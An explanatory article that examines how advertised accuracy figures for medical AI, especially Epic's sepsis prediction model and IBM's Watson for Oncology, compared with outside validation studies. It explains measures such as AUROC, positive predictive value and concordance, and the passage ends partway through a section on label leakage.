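# How accuracy claims for AI products in medicine and law outran the evidence

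## What an accuracy figure does and does not say

Companies that sell artificial intelligence (AI) to hospitals, law firms and the public usually quote a figure for its performance, such as how often it agrees with specialists, what it scored on a licensing exam, or how rarely it makes up a citation. A *capability claim* is a public statement that an AI product can do a task to a stated standard. Outside researchers have since tested many of these claims in medicine and law, and quite often found lower figures than the companies did.

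Epic Systems, a large American vendor of hospital records software, offers hospitals a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Researchers at the University of Michigan ran the model on their own hospital's patients and got 0.63, according to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

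The difference matters to a hospital that buys such a tool, because every false alarm takes a nurse or doctor away from somebody else, and every missed case is a patient who may get antibiotics late. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues point out in *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (2025) that makers of medical AI in the European Union must supply clinical evidence to get a product certified, but the public cannot see that evidence. Published papers are therefore often all that a hospital can check.

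### The measures, on 1,000 invented patients

Suppose 1,000 patients come into a hospital and 50 of them have some illness. A tool reads each record and either raises an alert or stays silent. *Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that the tool flags; let it be 80%. *Specificity* is the share of non-cases that the tool correctly leaves unflagged; let it be 90%. The patients then fall into four groups:

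| | Ill | Not ill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alert | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

*Positive predictive value* is the share of alerts that are true cases, here 40 out of 135, or about 30%. *Accuracy* is the share of all patients whom the tool sorts correctly, here 40 plus 855 out of 1,000, or 89.5%. A rule that declared every patient healthy would be 95% accurate, because 950 of them are healthy, but it would miss all 50 true cases.

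The rarer the illness, the easier it is for such a rule to beat a real model on accuracy, as Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, explain. The trouble is that accuracy counts a missed illness and a false alarm as equally bad, which is almost never how things stand in medicine. They recommend reporting a measure such as *net benefit*, which puts a price on each false alarm. Suppose doctors would accept up to nine false alarms to catch one case, so that a false alarm costs a ninth of what a found case is worth. Per 1,000 patients:

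- the tool scores 40 − 95/9, or about 29;
- declaring everybody healthy scores 0;
- raising an alert for everybody scores 50 − 950/9, or about −56.

The less accurate option is much better here. Calling everybody healthy would be better only if the harm from one false alarm were more than 40/95, or about 42%, of the benefit of finding one case.

Positive predictive value also depends on how common the illness is among the patients tested. In a clinic where only 10 people in 1,000 are ill, the same tool, with the same sensitivity and specificity, finds 8 of them and raises 99 false alarms. Its positive predictive value drops to about 7.5%, while its accuracy rises slightly to 89.9%. The effect also appears in real hospitals. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the second version of Epic's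 tool at four health systems. The health system with the highest AUROC (0.92) had a positive predictive value of 20%, while another, with an AUROC of 0.85 and more than three times as much sepsis, had 26%.

Many tools give each patient a score. The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen ill patient has a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. It does not depend on the score at which the hospital chooses to trigger an alert. The invented hospital has 50 × 950 = 47,500 possible pairs of one ill and one healthy patient. At an AUROC of 0.80, the tool gives the ill patient the higher score in 38,000 of those pairs, and at 0.63, in about 29,900.

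That count does not depend on where the hospital sets its alerts. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its estimates by 100 would make even a woman at extreme risk seem not to need the more extensive operation, yet the AUROC would stay the same. In their view, no AUROC is high enough on its own to make a model "useful".

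Readers do get this figure wrong. *Commonly used sepsis model fails to identify over two-thirds of patients*, a trade-press article in Hospital Pharmacy Europe, presented the 0.63 for Epic's tool as meaning that it identifies 63% of sepsis cases, but also reported that the tool had missed 67%.

### Products that answer in words

A *language model* is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train it further to follow instructions. It writes an answer by adding one likely piece of text after another, and the answer can be fluent whether or not it is true.

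*Retrieval-augmented generation* is an attempt to base a language model's answers on source documents. A search first fetches documents that look relevant to the question, such as court decisions or clinical guidelines, and the model writes its answer from them, usually with citations. The answer can still be wrong, because the search may fetch the wrong documents or the model may misreport the right ones.

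Developers commonly test such products on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Legal vendors advertise their products as avoiding or reducing *hallucination*, which is output that is false or cites a source that does not support it. Studies and vendors define the word differently. One definition includes answers that cite a real judgment for a point it does not contain, while a narrower one covers only invented cases, so two published hallucination rates may not be comparable. Products that tell people how urgently to seek care are commonly tested for *under-triage*, which means advising less urgent care than the case needs.

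*Concordance* is the share of cases in which a tool's advice matches that of a group of experts. (Statisticians also use the word for the AUROC, a different measure.) A high figure is evidence that the tool is right only to the extent that the experts are right, and experts disagree. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which seven expert radiologists judged whether each of 100 chest X-rays showed pneumonia. All seven agreed on 52, so a tool's score on the other 48 would depend on which experts the developer had asked.

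### From a test score to a benefit

A good score on the developer's own test is only the first step toward helping patients or clients. The tool also has to do well on data from a place or time that the developer did not use to build it, which *external validation* checks. The people who use the tool then have to do better work with it than without it, and that better work has to leave patients healthier or clients better served.

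Fryback and Thornbury (1991), in *The efficacy of diagnostic imaging*, set out a hierarchy of this sort for medical scans, running from image quality through accuracy and doctors' decisions to patients' health. They wrote that success at a lower level is "logically necessary, but not sufficient" for success at a higher one. A good figure for one level therefore does not show that the tool will succeed at the next, and the evidence supports this at each level.

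Accuracy measured at one site may not hold at another. *Radiology artificial intelligence*, a 2022 review, was able to compare results from the original site and other sites for 77 studies. Performance fell by 6% on average, but the change ranged from a 4% gain to a 44% loss, so the average is of little use to any one hospital. The fall was larger for models of cardiovascular disease. Van Calster and colleagues report that across 104 of these models, the median AUROC was 0.76 on the developers' data and 0.64 elsewhere. About a third of that fall is less worrying, because it arose from the new patients being more alike, which makes them harder to rank.

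Some accuracy figures change little when a product is tested outside the company's own sites. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, gathered 22 outside studies of Epic's prediction tools. The company's index of patients likely to deteriorate on the ward scored 0.79, against 0.80 at Epic's own test sites. Its end-of-life index fell further, to 0.76 from 0.89. Even the deterioration index ranged from 0.63 in one group of COVID-19 patients to 0.85 at one hospital in Connecticut, and a buyer could not have known beforehand which result it would get.

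What happens in a user's hands is a separate matter again. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care*, a review from 2026, has several instructive cases:

- A skin-imaging app in Swedish primary care reached an AUROC of 0.960 for melanoma. Every lesion went through the standard work-up anyway, so the study could not isolate any effect on how doctors managed patients.
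- A glaucoma system in Australian general practice reached 0.80 among 277 people with usable images. Staff failed to get a usable image from a substantial share of the people they recruited, and the 0.80 leaves those people out.
- In a randomised trial, software that searched health records for signs of dementia did not raise the rate of new diagnoses when clinics used it alone (10.3%, against 12.4% without it). Paired with a questionnaire for patients, it did, to 15.4%.
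- In another randomised trial, AI reading of electrocardiograms raised new diagnoses of a weakly pumping heart from 1.6% to 2.1%.

Finding new diagnoses does not prove that a tool improves patients' outcomes. Testing that requires a trial like the one *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes, which involved 598 emergency patients with sepsis. One hospital randomly assigned patients to either standard care or a computer warning combined with an automatic message to a pharmacist. The median wait for antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the warning and message, compared with 3.0 hours under standard care. Over the following 28 days, patients in the warning group spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 for standard care. Because the trial tested the warning and the pharmacist together, the improvement cannot be attributed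 to the software alone. No AUROC could have predicted the result, because the improvement depended on how staff responded.

Few studies measure effects on patients' health. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* covers 20 studies, one with 30,405 participants, and none measured patients' health. Antonissen and colleagues looked for peer-reviewed papers on 173 radiology products on sale in Europe in March 2023. They found none for 34% of the products, and only papers on technical performance or stand-alone accuracy for another 35%. The remaining 31% had at least one paper that went beyond these measures, though a comparison of radiologists working with and without the software was enough to count. Antonissen and colleagues note that two large breast-screening studies have appeared since, and that evidence this strong is still concentrated in breast imaging.

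### How a claim fails

When an outside test contradicts an advertised accuracy figure, the company has sometimes made a mistake. It may have miscounted, picked easy cases, or tested the tool on the same records it learned from. The last of these is an old problem. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* warns that a model's performance often looks excellent on its development data and is much lower on separate data, even from the same population. A figure produced this way is wrong even for new patients at the site where the data were collected, and the company should withdraw it.

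In other cases the figure is calculated correctly but measures something other than what the buyer supposes. This is a problem of *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures the ability that people take it to measure. Van Calster and colleagues discuss a model for spotting hip fractures on X-rays that had an AUROC of 0.78. When its testers compared patients of similar age, sex, weight, pain and recent falls, the AUROC dropped to 0.67. Using such patient information is defensible, since age and falls do bear on fractures. But when the testers also matched patients on hospital details such as the make of scanner and the priority of the order, the AUROC dropped to 0.52, close to the 0.5 expected from chance, which showed that most of the model's apparent skill at reading bones had come from these patient and hospital details.

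The Michigan sepsis result is at least partly a matter of definition. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, told the University of Michigan that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that the two sides defined the onset of sepsis differently. The unit of counting can matter as much as the definition. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) evaluated the second version of Epic's tool at one hospital network. They got an AUROC of 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score and 0.62 when they assessed the tool's predictions hour by hour. Both figures are correct, but the 0.62 is closer to what a doctor experiences when receiving alerts as they come.

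An accuracy figure can also be correct but apply to different patients, another time or another version of the product. EuroSCORE, for example, is a model that predicts the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. In Britain and Ireland at the start of the 2000s, it predicted 5.6% mortality, and 4.1% of patients died. A decade later it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died. The AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 over the whole period, so a hospital that tracked only the AUROC would have missed the growing overestimate of risk.

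An accuracy figure applies only to the version of the product that was tested. The second version of Epic's sepsis tool outperformed the first at all four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, so critics cannot fairly judge it by the first version's figure of 0.63. Hospitals on the first version cannot claim the second's results either, and by Epic's count more than 100 organisations were still running the first version in August 2025.

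## Agreement with specialists as evidence for Watson for Oncology

Watson for Oncology was a program that recommended treatments for individual cancer patients. IBM developed it with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, a leading cancer hospital in New York, and began selling it in the mid-2010s. Most of the public research on it consisted of concordance studies, which measured how often its recommendations agreed with those of a hospital's own specialists. IBM advertised the results, the highest of which showed very high agreement.

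### How Memorial Sloan Kettering trained the program

A doctor or nurse entered a patient's details, such as age, tumour stage and earlier treatment. The program then sorted possible treatments into green for "recommended", orange for "for consideration" and red for "not recommended". It also supplied supporting journal articles. Hospitals paid $200 to $1,000 per patient, according to Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, which republished a 2017 investigation by the medical news site STAT.

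Watson's recommendations came from a couple of dozen doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, who told the program how to treat each kind of patient, though an IBM sales representative told the reporters that the system could sift through masses of data and identify "even new approaches" to cancer care. The literature search only added background to a choice the doctors had already made. For example, Taewoo Kang, a breast surgeon in South Korea, said the program would sometimes recommend a taxane, a type of chemotherapy, for a patient whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes, and support the advice with a study of patients whose cancer had spread there.

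The reporters sat in on a training session for bladder cancer with three oncologists and five IBM engineers. The group had to decide what the program should recommend when a cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. There was little evidence for any option, as one of the doctors said, but the group still had to give each treatment a colour. The training drew on what the hospital's doctors preferred to prescribe, not on how long earlier patients had lived after each treatment.

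A concordance study of Watson for Oncology therefore largely compared the judgment of doctors in New York, delivered through software, with that of doctors elsewhere.

### The advertised figures

In December 2016 IBM's *Putting Watson to the Test for Cancer Care* announced that the program had agreed with the tumour board at Manipal Hospitals in India in 90% of breast cancer cases. A tumour board is a group of specialists who meet to decide on treatment, and Manipal's had 12 to 15 members. The following year IBM's *A Trusted Treatment Option from Watson* reported agreement at the same hospital of 96% for lung cancer, 93% for rectal cancer and 81% for colon cancer. Some of the trade press described this agreement as accuracy, as in Healthcare IT News' *IBM Watson accurately matches oncologists' advice, study finds*.

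The first of the two posts disclosed weaker results too. Agreement had been 73% before the board reviewed the cases again, and it was 45% for metastatic cancer, which has spread to other parts of the body. The post said that "Watson wasn't wrong" in the metastatic cases and that doctors had often overridden sound advice because of a patient's circumstances, but it reported no test of that explanation.

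The reported figures are also inconsistent. HMP Global Learning Network reported 90% agreement overall, 80% for non-metastatic disease and 45% for metastatic disease. Overall agreement cannot be 90% if neither group exceeds 80%. If about four in five patients had non-metastatic disease, it would be 73%. The two lower figures therefore probably come from the first comparison and the 90% from the second.

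### From 93% to 46%

The full breast cancer study appeared in a journal in 2018, with the headline agreement figure up to 93%. Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues (2018), in *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations*, compared the program's recommendations with the Manipal board's for 638 breast cancers from 2014 to 2016. Four of the eleven authors worked for IBM or had retired from it. Coiera (2018), in *Journal Review*, reviewed the methods and arrived at a figure half as large.

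The Manipal study left out four rarer types of breast cancer because Watson had no training in them, so its 93% agreement figure does not cover those patients. The abstract does not mention the exclusion. The effect on the Manipal figure is hard to judge without knowing how many patients the researchers left out, but a Chinese lung cancer study illustrates how exclusions can affect results. It started with 182 patients, dropped 33 whom the program could not handle, and found agreement in 65.8% of the remaining 149. If the 33 had counted as failures, the figure would have been about 54%.

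The next problem is that people did part of the work. Two senior oncology trainees read each patient's records, picked out the facts the program needed and typed them in. Finding those facts may well be harder than matching them to a treatment. The paper did not report whether the two trainees would have entered the same facts for the same patient, which reporting standards for such studies are meant to ensure that papers include. A hospital where a busy nurse enters the data could get different advice for the same patient.

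The board had made some of its decisions as early as 2014, while the program gave its advice in 2016, and treatments had changed in between. To allow for this, the researchers asked the board to review cases again, but only those where it had disagreed with the program, so agreement could not fall. It rose from 73% to 93%, which means that about 128 of some 172 disagreements became agreements. If the board had also reviewed the 466 or so cases where it had originally agreed with the program, it might have changed its mind about some of them. If it had moved away from the program's advice in one in ten of those, the final figure would have been about 86%.

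Coiera concludes that only the 73% is usable. That seems slightly harsh on IBM. The program could recommend treatments that did not exist when the board met, which lowered the 73%, and a 2014 decision that already matched 2016 advice is less likely than most to have gone out of date. If the board and the program had been choosing from the same treatments, agreement would probably have been between the two figures, but the study does not show where.

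The researchers counted a case as agreement if the board's choice was among the green or orange treatments. They did not report how many orange options the program usually listed, and a longer list is more likely to include the board's choice. When Coiera counted only the green treatments, agreement at the first comparison was 46%.

| What counted as agreement | Share | Patients out of 638 (approximate) |
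|---|---|---|
| Green or orange, after a second look at the disagreements | 93% | 593 |
| Green or orange, first comparison | 73% | 466 |
| Green only, first comparison | 46% | 293 |

All three figures are correctly calculated. The 73% is how often the program listed the board's choice as at least acceptable, which is useful for a hospital to know because doctors see the orange options on the screen too. The 46% is closer to how often the program would have made the same choice as the board. Most people who read that a computer "agrees" with specialists would probably take that to mean it makes the same choice.

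### Results at other hospitals

Oncologists at Rigshospitalet, a large hospital in Copenhagen, tried the program in 2017 on 31 virtual patients. They fully agreed with its advice for about a third of them, found it tolerable for another third, and considered it seriously flawed for the rest. The hospital decided not to buy the program. With only 31 patients, the true rate of full agreement could be anywhere between about a fifth and a half. The Danish 33% counts only full agreement, so its nearest Indian equivalent is the 46% rather than the 93%.

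South Korean results also depend on the counting rule. Choi, Chung and colleagues (2019), in *Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology*, studied 65 patients with advanced stomach cancer at Gil Medical Center in Incheon. The program's green options matched the hospital team's choice for 27 patients (41.5%). Counting the orange options as well raised this to 57 (87.7%). IBM had earlier quoted 49% for "certain gastric cancer cases" at the same hospital. The published study is the better source because it gives the patient counts and the rule. IBM's 49% is much closer to the green-only result, so its post may have listed a green-only figure for Korea alongside figures for India that also counted orange options.

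*Early experience with Watson for oncology in Korean patients with colorectal cancer* (Kim, Woo and colleagues, 2019) found 46.4% agreement at the same hospital when only green options were counted, and 87.0% when orange options were included. IBM reported 73% agreement for high-risk colon cancer at that hospital. In Thailand, agreement across 211 cases was 83%, ranging from 76% for breast cancer to 91% for lung cancer.

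Zhou, Zeng and Li (2021), in *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application*, pooled nine studies with 2,463 patients from India, China and South Korea. Watson's green options alone matched the doctors' choice in 52.7% of cases. When orange options were also counted, agreement was 81.5%, based on the eight studies (1,807 patients) that allowed this comparison.

| Where | Cancer | Patients | Green only | Green or orange |
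|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipal, India | Breast | 638 | 46% | 73%, then 93% |
| Gil, South Korea | Stomach | 65 | 41.5% | 87.7% |
| Gil, South Korea | Colon and rectum | 69 | 46.4% | 87.0% |
| Pooled studies | Seven types | 2,463 (green only); 1,807 (with orange) | 52.7% | 81.5% |

There is some reason to doubt the pooled figures. The paper's counts by cancer stage add up to 84% agreement, not 81.5%. A more important problem is that the pool seems to include Manipal's breast cancer results from after the second look. Manipal supplied 1,000 of the patients, more than half of those behind the higher figure. The pool has 792 agreements among 890 breast cancer patients. If Manipal had contributed its original 73%, or about 466 agreements, the other 252 patients would have had to supply an impossible 326. Using the first comparison instead would lower the pooled result by about seven percentage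 points. The green-only figure has the same problem, because Manipal's 46% would fit the total only if virtually every other breast cancer patient had been a match.

Agreement was also far below the average in some groups. Of the 107 stomach cancer patients in the pool, 65 were from Gil and 42 were in China. The program agreed with the doctors in China in only 5 of their 42 cases, even with orange options counted as agreement.

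### Do local guidelines explain the disagreement?

IBM attributed the low stomach cancer figure to differences between countries in guidelines and available drugs. If so, a low score outside America would not mean that the advice was bad, only that it followed American practice.

There is quite good evidence that many disagreements reflected local differences in treatment and insurance. Choi and colleagues listed the reasons for all 38 of their disagreements over green options. In 19 of them, the Korean doctors wanted to follow surgery with S-1, a drug combination that is routine in Korea but not in the United States. In three more, the patient turned down a drug that Korean health insurance did not cover. Only two disagreements arose because the program overlooked a complicated medical history. For the Chinese lung cancer study, researchers calculated that adding two locally used treatments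 to the program's options would have raised agreement from 65.8% to 93.2%. Arriaga, Hekmat and colleagues, a group that included IBM staff, also found in *A systematic review of concordance studies using Watson for Oncology* that agreement on breast cancer varied by country, and concluded that the product needed local versions.

But this explanation fits bowel cancer less well. Kim and colleagues checked both the Korean doctors' choices and the program's green recommendations against the American guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network. The doctors' choices complied in 97.1% of cases and the program's recommendations in 88.4%. The guidelines often allow several treatments, and most of the disagreement was about which to put first. The program tended to rank older drug regimens higher, using a scoring method that IBM kept secret. The study was small, and only one gastroenterologist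 judged compliance, but it suggests that some of the disagreement came from local practice at Memorial Sloan Kettering rather than in Korea.

Adapting Watson for Oncology to each country would raise its agreement with the doctors there by teaching it what they already do. Nan Chen, who managed the program at Bumrungrad International Hospital in Bangkok, said his colleagues saw little use in that. "You don't need to turn around and put those treatments in Watson", he told the reporters, just to have the program repeat them.

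Chen was much more enthusiastic about a hospital in Mongolia that had no cancer specialists. Its doctors followed the program's advice nearly 100% of the time. For their patients, advice that matched a good tumour board's could be a great improvement, and this is the strongest case for the product. But the doctors' near-perfect agreement with the program is not evidence of its quality, because they had adopted its opinion and had none of their own to compare it with.

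### Whether agreement can show that advice is good

Critics of IBM's marketing have made the more basic objection that concordance would not show the advice was good even if every hospital had found 93%. A program and a group of doctors may agree because both chose the best treatment or because both are out of date, and when they disagree, either may be right. Concordance figures don't measure what happened to the patients, so they can't be used to distinguish these cases.

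The objection is correct, but agreement is still some evidence, because high agreement with good doctors rules out a really bad program. Suppose that each of 100 patients has one best treatment, and that the tumour board picks it for 80 of them. A program that agrees with the board on 93 patients must then pick the best treatment for between 73 and 87 of the 100. A program that agrees on only 46 could pick it for as few as 26 or as many as 66.

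Nobody had measured how often the boards in the concordance studies were right. Whatever that figure was, a program that agrees with the board on 93 of 100 patients can improve on the board's choice for at most 7. A hospital with a strong board, such as Manipal's, would be paying for whatever good advice the program gave when it disagreed with the board, but a concordance study counts every disagreement as a failure.

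Examining the disagreements to see who was right is therefore more informative. IBM eventually paid for a study that did this. In *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions*, Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues (2021) paired the program's green option for patients from the Bangkok hospital with the treatment each patient's doctor had chosen, which gave 313 pairs. The two treatments were identical in 166 pairs. A panel of experienced oncologists from the hospital judged the other 147 without knowing which treatment came from the program.

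The panel found the program's option unacceptable in 75 of the 147 pairs and the doctor's in 47. Both counts include 28 pairs in which it rejected both options. It considered the program's treatment better in 37 cases and the doctor's in 61. The difference in rejections was largest in lung cancer, where the panel rejected only the program's option 19 times and only the doctor's 4 times. In breast cancer the counts were close, at 18 and 15.

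These results count against the idea that the program was generally right when doctors overrode it. They also show that it could sometimes have helped. A doctor who could recognise the 37 cases out of 313 (about 12%) would have made better decisions with the program than without it, but the study did not test whether doctors could recognise them.

The panel's standard favored the hospital's doctors, because "acceptable" meant in line with the hospital's own practice. On the other hand, the researchers included only cases in which the program's options were available in Thailand, which removed a common reason for disagreement. They also assumed that identical treatments were acceptable and never showed them to the panel. One of the rejected pairs casts doubt on that assumption. For a patient with rectal cancer, the program and the doctor proposed very similar combinations of chemotherapy and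 radiation, and the panel considered both out of date. If the two had been identical, the study would have counted the case as a success.

Suwanvecho and colleagues also mention a study of a tumour board that used the program for high-risk breast cancer. The board changed its decision in 5% of cases, and compliance with guidelines rose from 89% to 97%. The two results must come from different sets of cases, since changing 5% of decisions cannot raise compliance by eight percentage points. They are closer to evidence of usefulness than any concordance figure, but they don't show that patients lived longer.

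### The internal documents

IBM knew about many of these weaknesses. *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (STAT, 2018) reported on two slide presentations from June and July 2017 by Andrew Norden, an oncologist and then deputy chief health officer of IBM's health division. Norden also co-wrote the 93% paper.

According to the slides, customers and IBM's own medical specialists had found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". In one, the program recommended chemotherapy and bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. Bevacizumab's label warns doctors not to give it to patients with serious bleeding. One of IBM's promotional posts includes a photograph of the tumour board at Jupiter Hospital in Florida. A doctor there had told the company, "We bought it for marketing",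 and the hospital could not use the program for most cases.

According to the slides, the program's training was at fault. For each type of cancer, one or two doctors had trained the program on patients invented by doctors and engineers. The number of invented cases ranged from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer, and IBM had chosen these numbers without consulting statisticians. Yet IBM had said in product information on its website in February 2017 that the program compared patients with "thousands of historical cases".

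Memorial Sloan Kettering had a reasonable argument for training Watson on invented patients. It said that it had started with real records, but that old cases reflect old treatments and invented ones can cover a wider range of options. Some outside experts told STAT that the approach could work if the cases resembled real patients. The complaint about IBM's marketing still holds, because a hospital that believed Watson had learned from thousands of real cases was buying a system trained on the preferences of a few doctors.

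The slides described the concordance studies as "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely", which fits what Coiera later found in the breast cancer paper. They also advised against a rigorous trial while the product was on sale, calling it "a very high-risk endeavor that could be embarrassing at best". In public, Norden had dismissed the idea that IBM should have run a trial before selling the program, saying that nobody had run a randomised trial of parachutes for paratroopers either.

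IBM replied that it had improved the product through 11 software releases in the previous year, and that its cancer and genomics products had supported the care of more than 84,000 patients at 230 hospitals. *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM's Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds* (Morris, 2018) quotes IBM as calling the report "not an accurate or timely representation". Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed that the bevacizumab advice had appeared during system testing and that no real patient had received it. *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (Advisory Board, 2018) reports that the hospital said the same of the unsafe recommendations in general.

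Other outlets repeated STAT's report about patient harm in stronger terms. STAT wrote only that the documents did not mention harm to patients. Morris, writing in Fortune, stated that "no patients were harmed", and Healthcare Dive said STAT had reported that no patients died as a result of the advice. The evidence supports only STAT's original wording. Slides about customer complaints would not reliably record harm, and the concordance studies did not track patients' outcomes. The program may well have hurt no one, since most hospitals had specialists who could overrule it, but no study established this.

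### MD Anderson and the end of the business

Accounts of Watson's failure often include a second cancer project, at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, but that was a different product, called the Oncology Expert Advisor. The hospital and IBM announced it in October 2013, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *MD Anderson may sever IBM Watson partnership*, and put it on hold in late 2016. ITPro's *University of Texas pulls plug on IBM Big Data project* (2017) describes its purpose as analysing the records of patients with lung cancer or leukaemia, so that doctors could offer advice and match patients with clinical trials.

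The project cost $62.1 million. The Cancer Letter's *Audit* reported that a University of Texas audit found the hospital had skirted the university system's purchasing rules. The audit reviewed procurement, so it is not evidence about the quality of Watson for Oncology's advice. The project leader, Lynda Chin, said her team spent many hours trying to get Watson to read medical records, with their abbreviations, errors and differing styles. In the Manipal study, the two oncology trainees had handled the records by hand.

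In 2018 IBM laid off staff in its health division and scaled back another part of its hospital business, citing weak demand. In January 2022 it agreed to sell the division's data and analytics business to Francisco Partners, an investment firm.

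## Hospital records as evidence for the Epic sepsis model

The Watson studies could only compare a program's advice with doctors' opinions. Hospitals can check the predictions of Epic's sepsis model against their own records of who developed sepsis and when. This should be firmer evidence, but doctors create those records, and many of the entries that point to sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics, are there because a doctor already suspected it.

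### How the first version worked

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It plays a part in about a third of hospital deaths in the United States. No single test can show whether a patient has it, and the early symptoms are vague. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% rise in deaths. A warning could therefore save lives if it came an hour before doctors would have noticed the sepsis, but once they have noticed, it only interrupts them.

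Epic built the first version of its sepsis model from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. The model is a *penalised logistic regression*, a formula that gives each item in the record a fixed weight, adds up the weighted items and converts the total into a risk score from 0 to 100. The penalty keeps the weights small, so the formula relies less on chance patterns in the data. In Siwicki's *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, Emily Barey of Epic says the model uses 50 variables, including laboratory results, vital signs, past hospital visits and medication orders. The medications included antibiotics.

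To fit the model, Epic had to identify which past patients had sepsis. It used diagnosis codes from hospital bills, and set the onset at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. Karandeep Singh told the University of Michigan that hospitals and departments bill differently, so the codes don't reliably show who had sepsis. The choice of onset is probably the more serious problem, because it meant the model learned to predict sepsis that was, in Singh's words, "recognized by clinicians at the time it was recognized by clinicians".

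There were signs as early as 2019 that the model's alerts could come late. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019), which had an Epic employee among its authors, tested the model on 8,206 hospitalisations in Colorado, using billing codes to define sepsis. The model reached an AUROC of 0.73, better than the 0.62 for the warning score the hospitals already used. But it crossed the alert threshold a median of seven hours after staff had first drawn blood to measure lactate, a test doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. The delay may be partly because the model was not running in the emergency departments.

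### The Michigan test and Epic's reply

Two years later, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) made the model notorious. The study examined 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. It defined sepsis by combining the surveillance criteria of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) with diagnosis codes backed by signs of inflammation and organ failure, rather than relying on billing codes alone.

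The AUROC was 0.63. Epic's 0.76 to 0.83 came from its internal documentation and from data it had reported with other health systems, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Michigan's hospital sent an alert at a score of 6 or more, which divided the hospitalisations as follows:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
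| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases while raising alerts on 18% of all hospitalisations. Its positive predictive value was 12%, so staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one case. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that staff would have made 109 checks per case if they had rechecked patients at every high score to find those who would develop sepsis within four hours.

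The Epic model flagged about 21% of the septic patients whom doctors were late in treating. In the paper and several news reports, the figure is only 7% of the septic patients whom clinicians had missed. That widely repeated figure is unfair to Epic because it was calculated from all 2,552 patients with sepsis, including those treated on time. Of these, 183 had an alert and did not get antibiotics in time. Among the 1,709 patients without an alert, 60% got timely antibiotics, which leaves about 680 who did not. The model therefore flagged 183 of roughly 870 patients who were treated late. Even 21% is poor, since staff would have had to work through 38 alerts for each of those 183 patients.

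In Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic said that the researchers had used a "hypothetical configuration" with a low threshold and without the tuning that a hospital should do first. It added that the model would probably have caught the 183 patients. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms but raised the share of missed cases above 67%. The threshold also cannot explain the AUROC, which does not depend on it. Michigan's hospital actually used the threshold of 6, which was within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggested. The first version's weights were fixed, so tuning by a hospital could do little to change how the model ranked patients.

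Singh's explanation, that the two sides had defined sepsis differently, is more convincing. Dutta and colleagues cite another hospital study that used billing codes and got an AUROC of 0.83, the top of Epic's range. But the Colorado hospitals also used billing codes and got 0.73, so the definition can't fully explain the difference. The mix of patients matters too. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals with more than 800,000 patient encounters. The model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, perhaps because sepsis is harder to distinguish from a very sick patient's other problems.

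### Predictions that repeat a doctor's suspicion

Suppose two patients have the same fever, but a doctor is worried about one of them and orders antibiotics. The model uses the order as an input and raises that patient's score, and some hours later the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. The prediction counts as correct but gives the doctor no new information, a problem researchers call *label leakage*.

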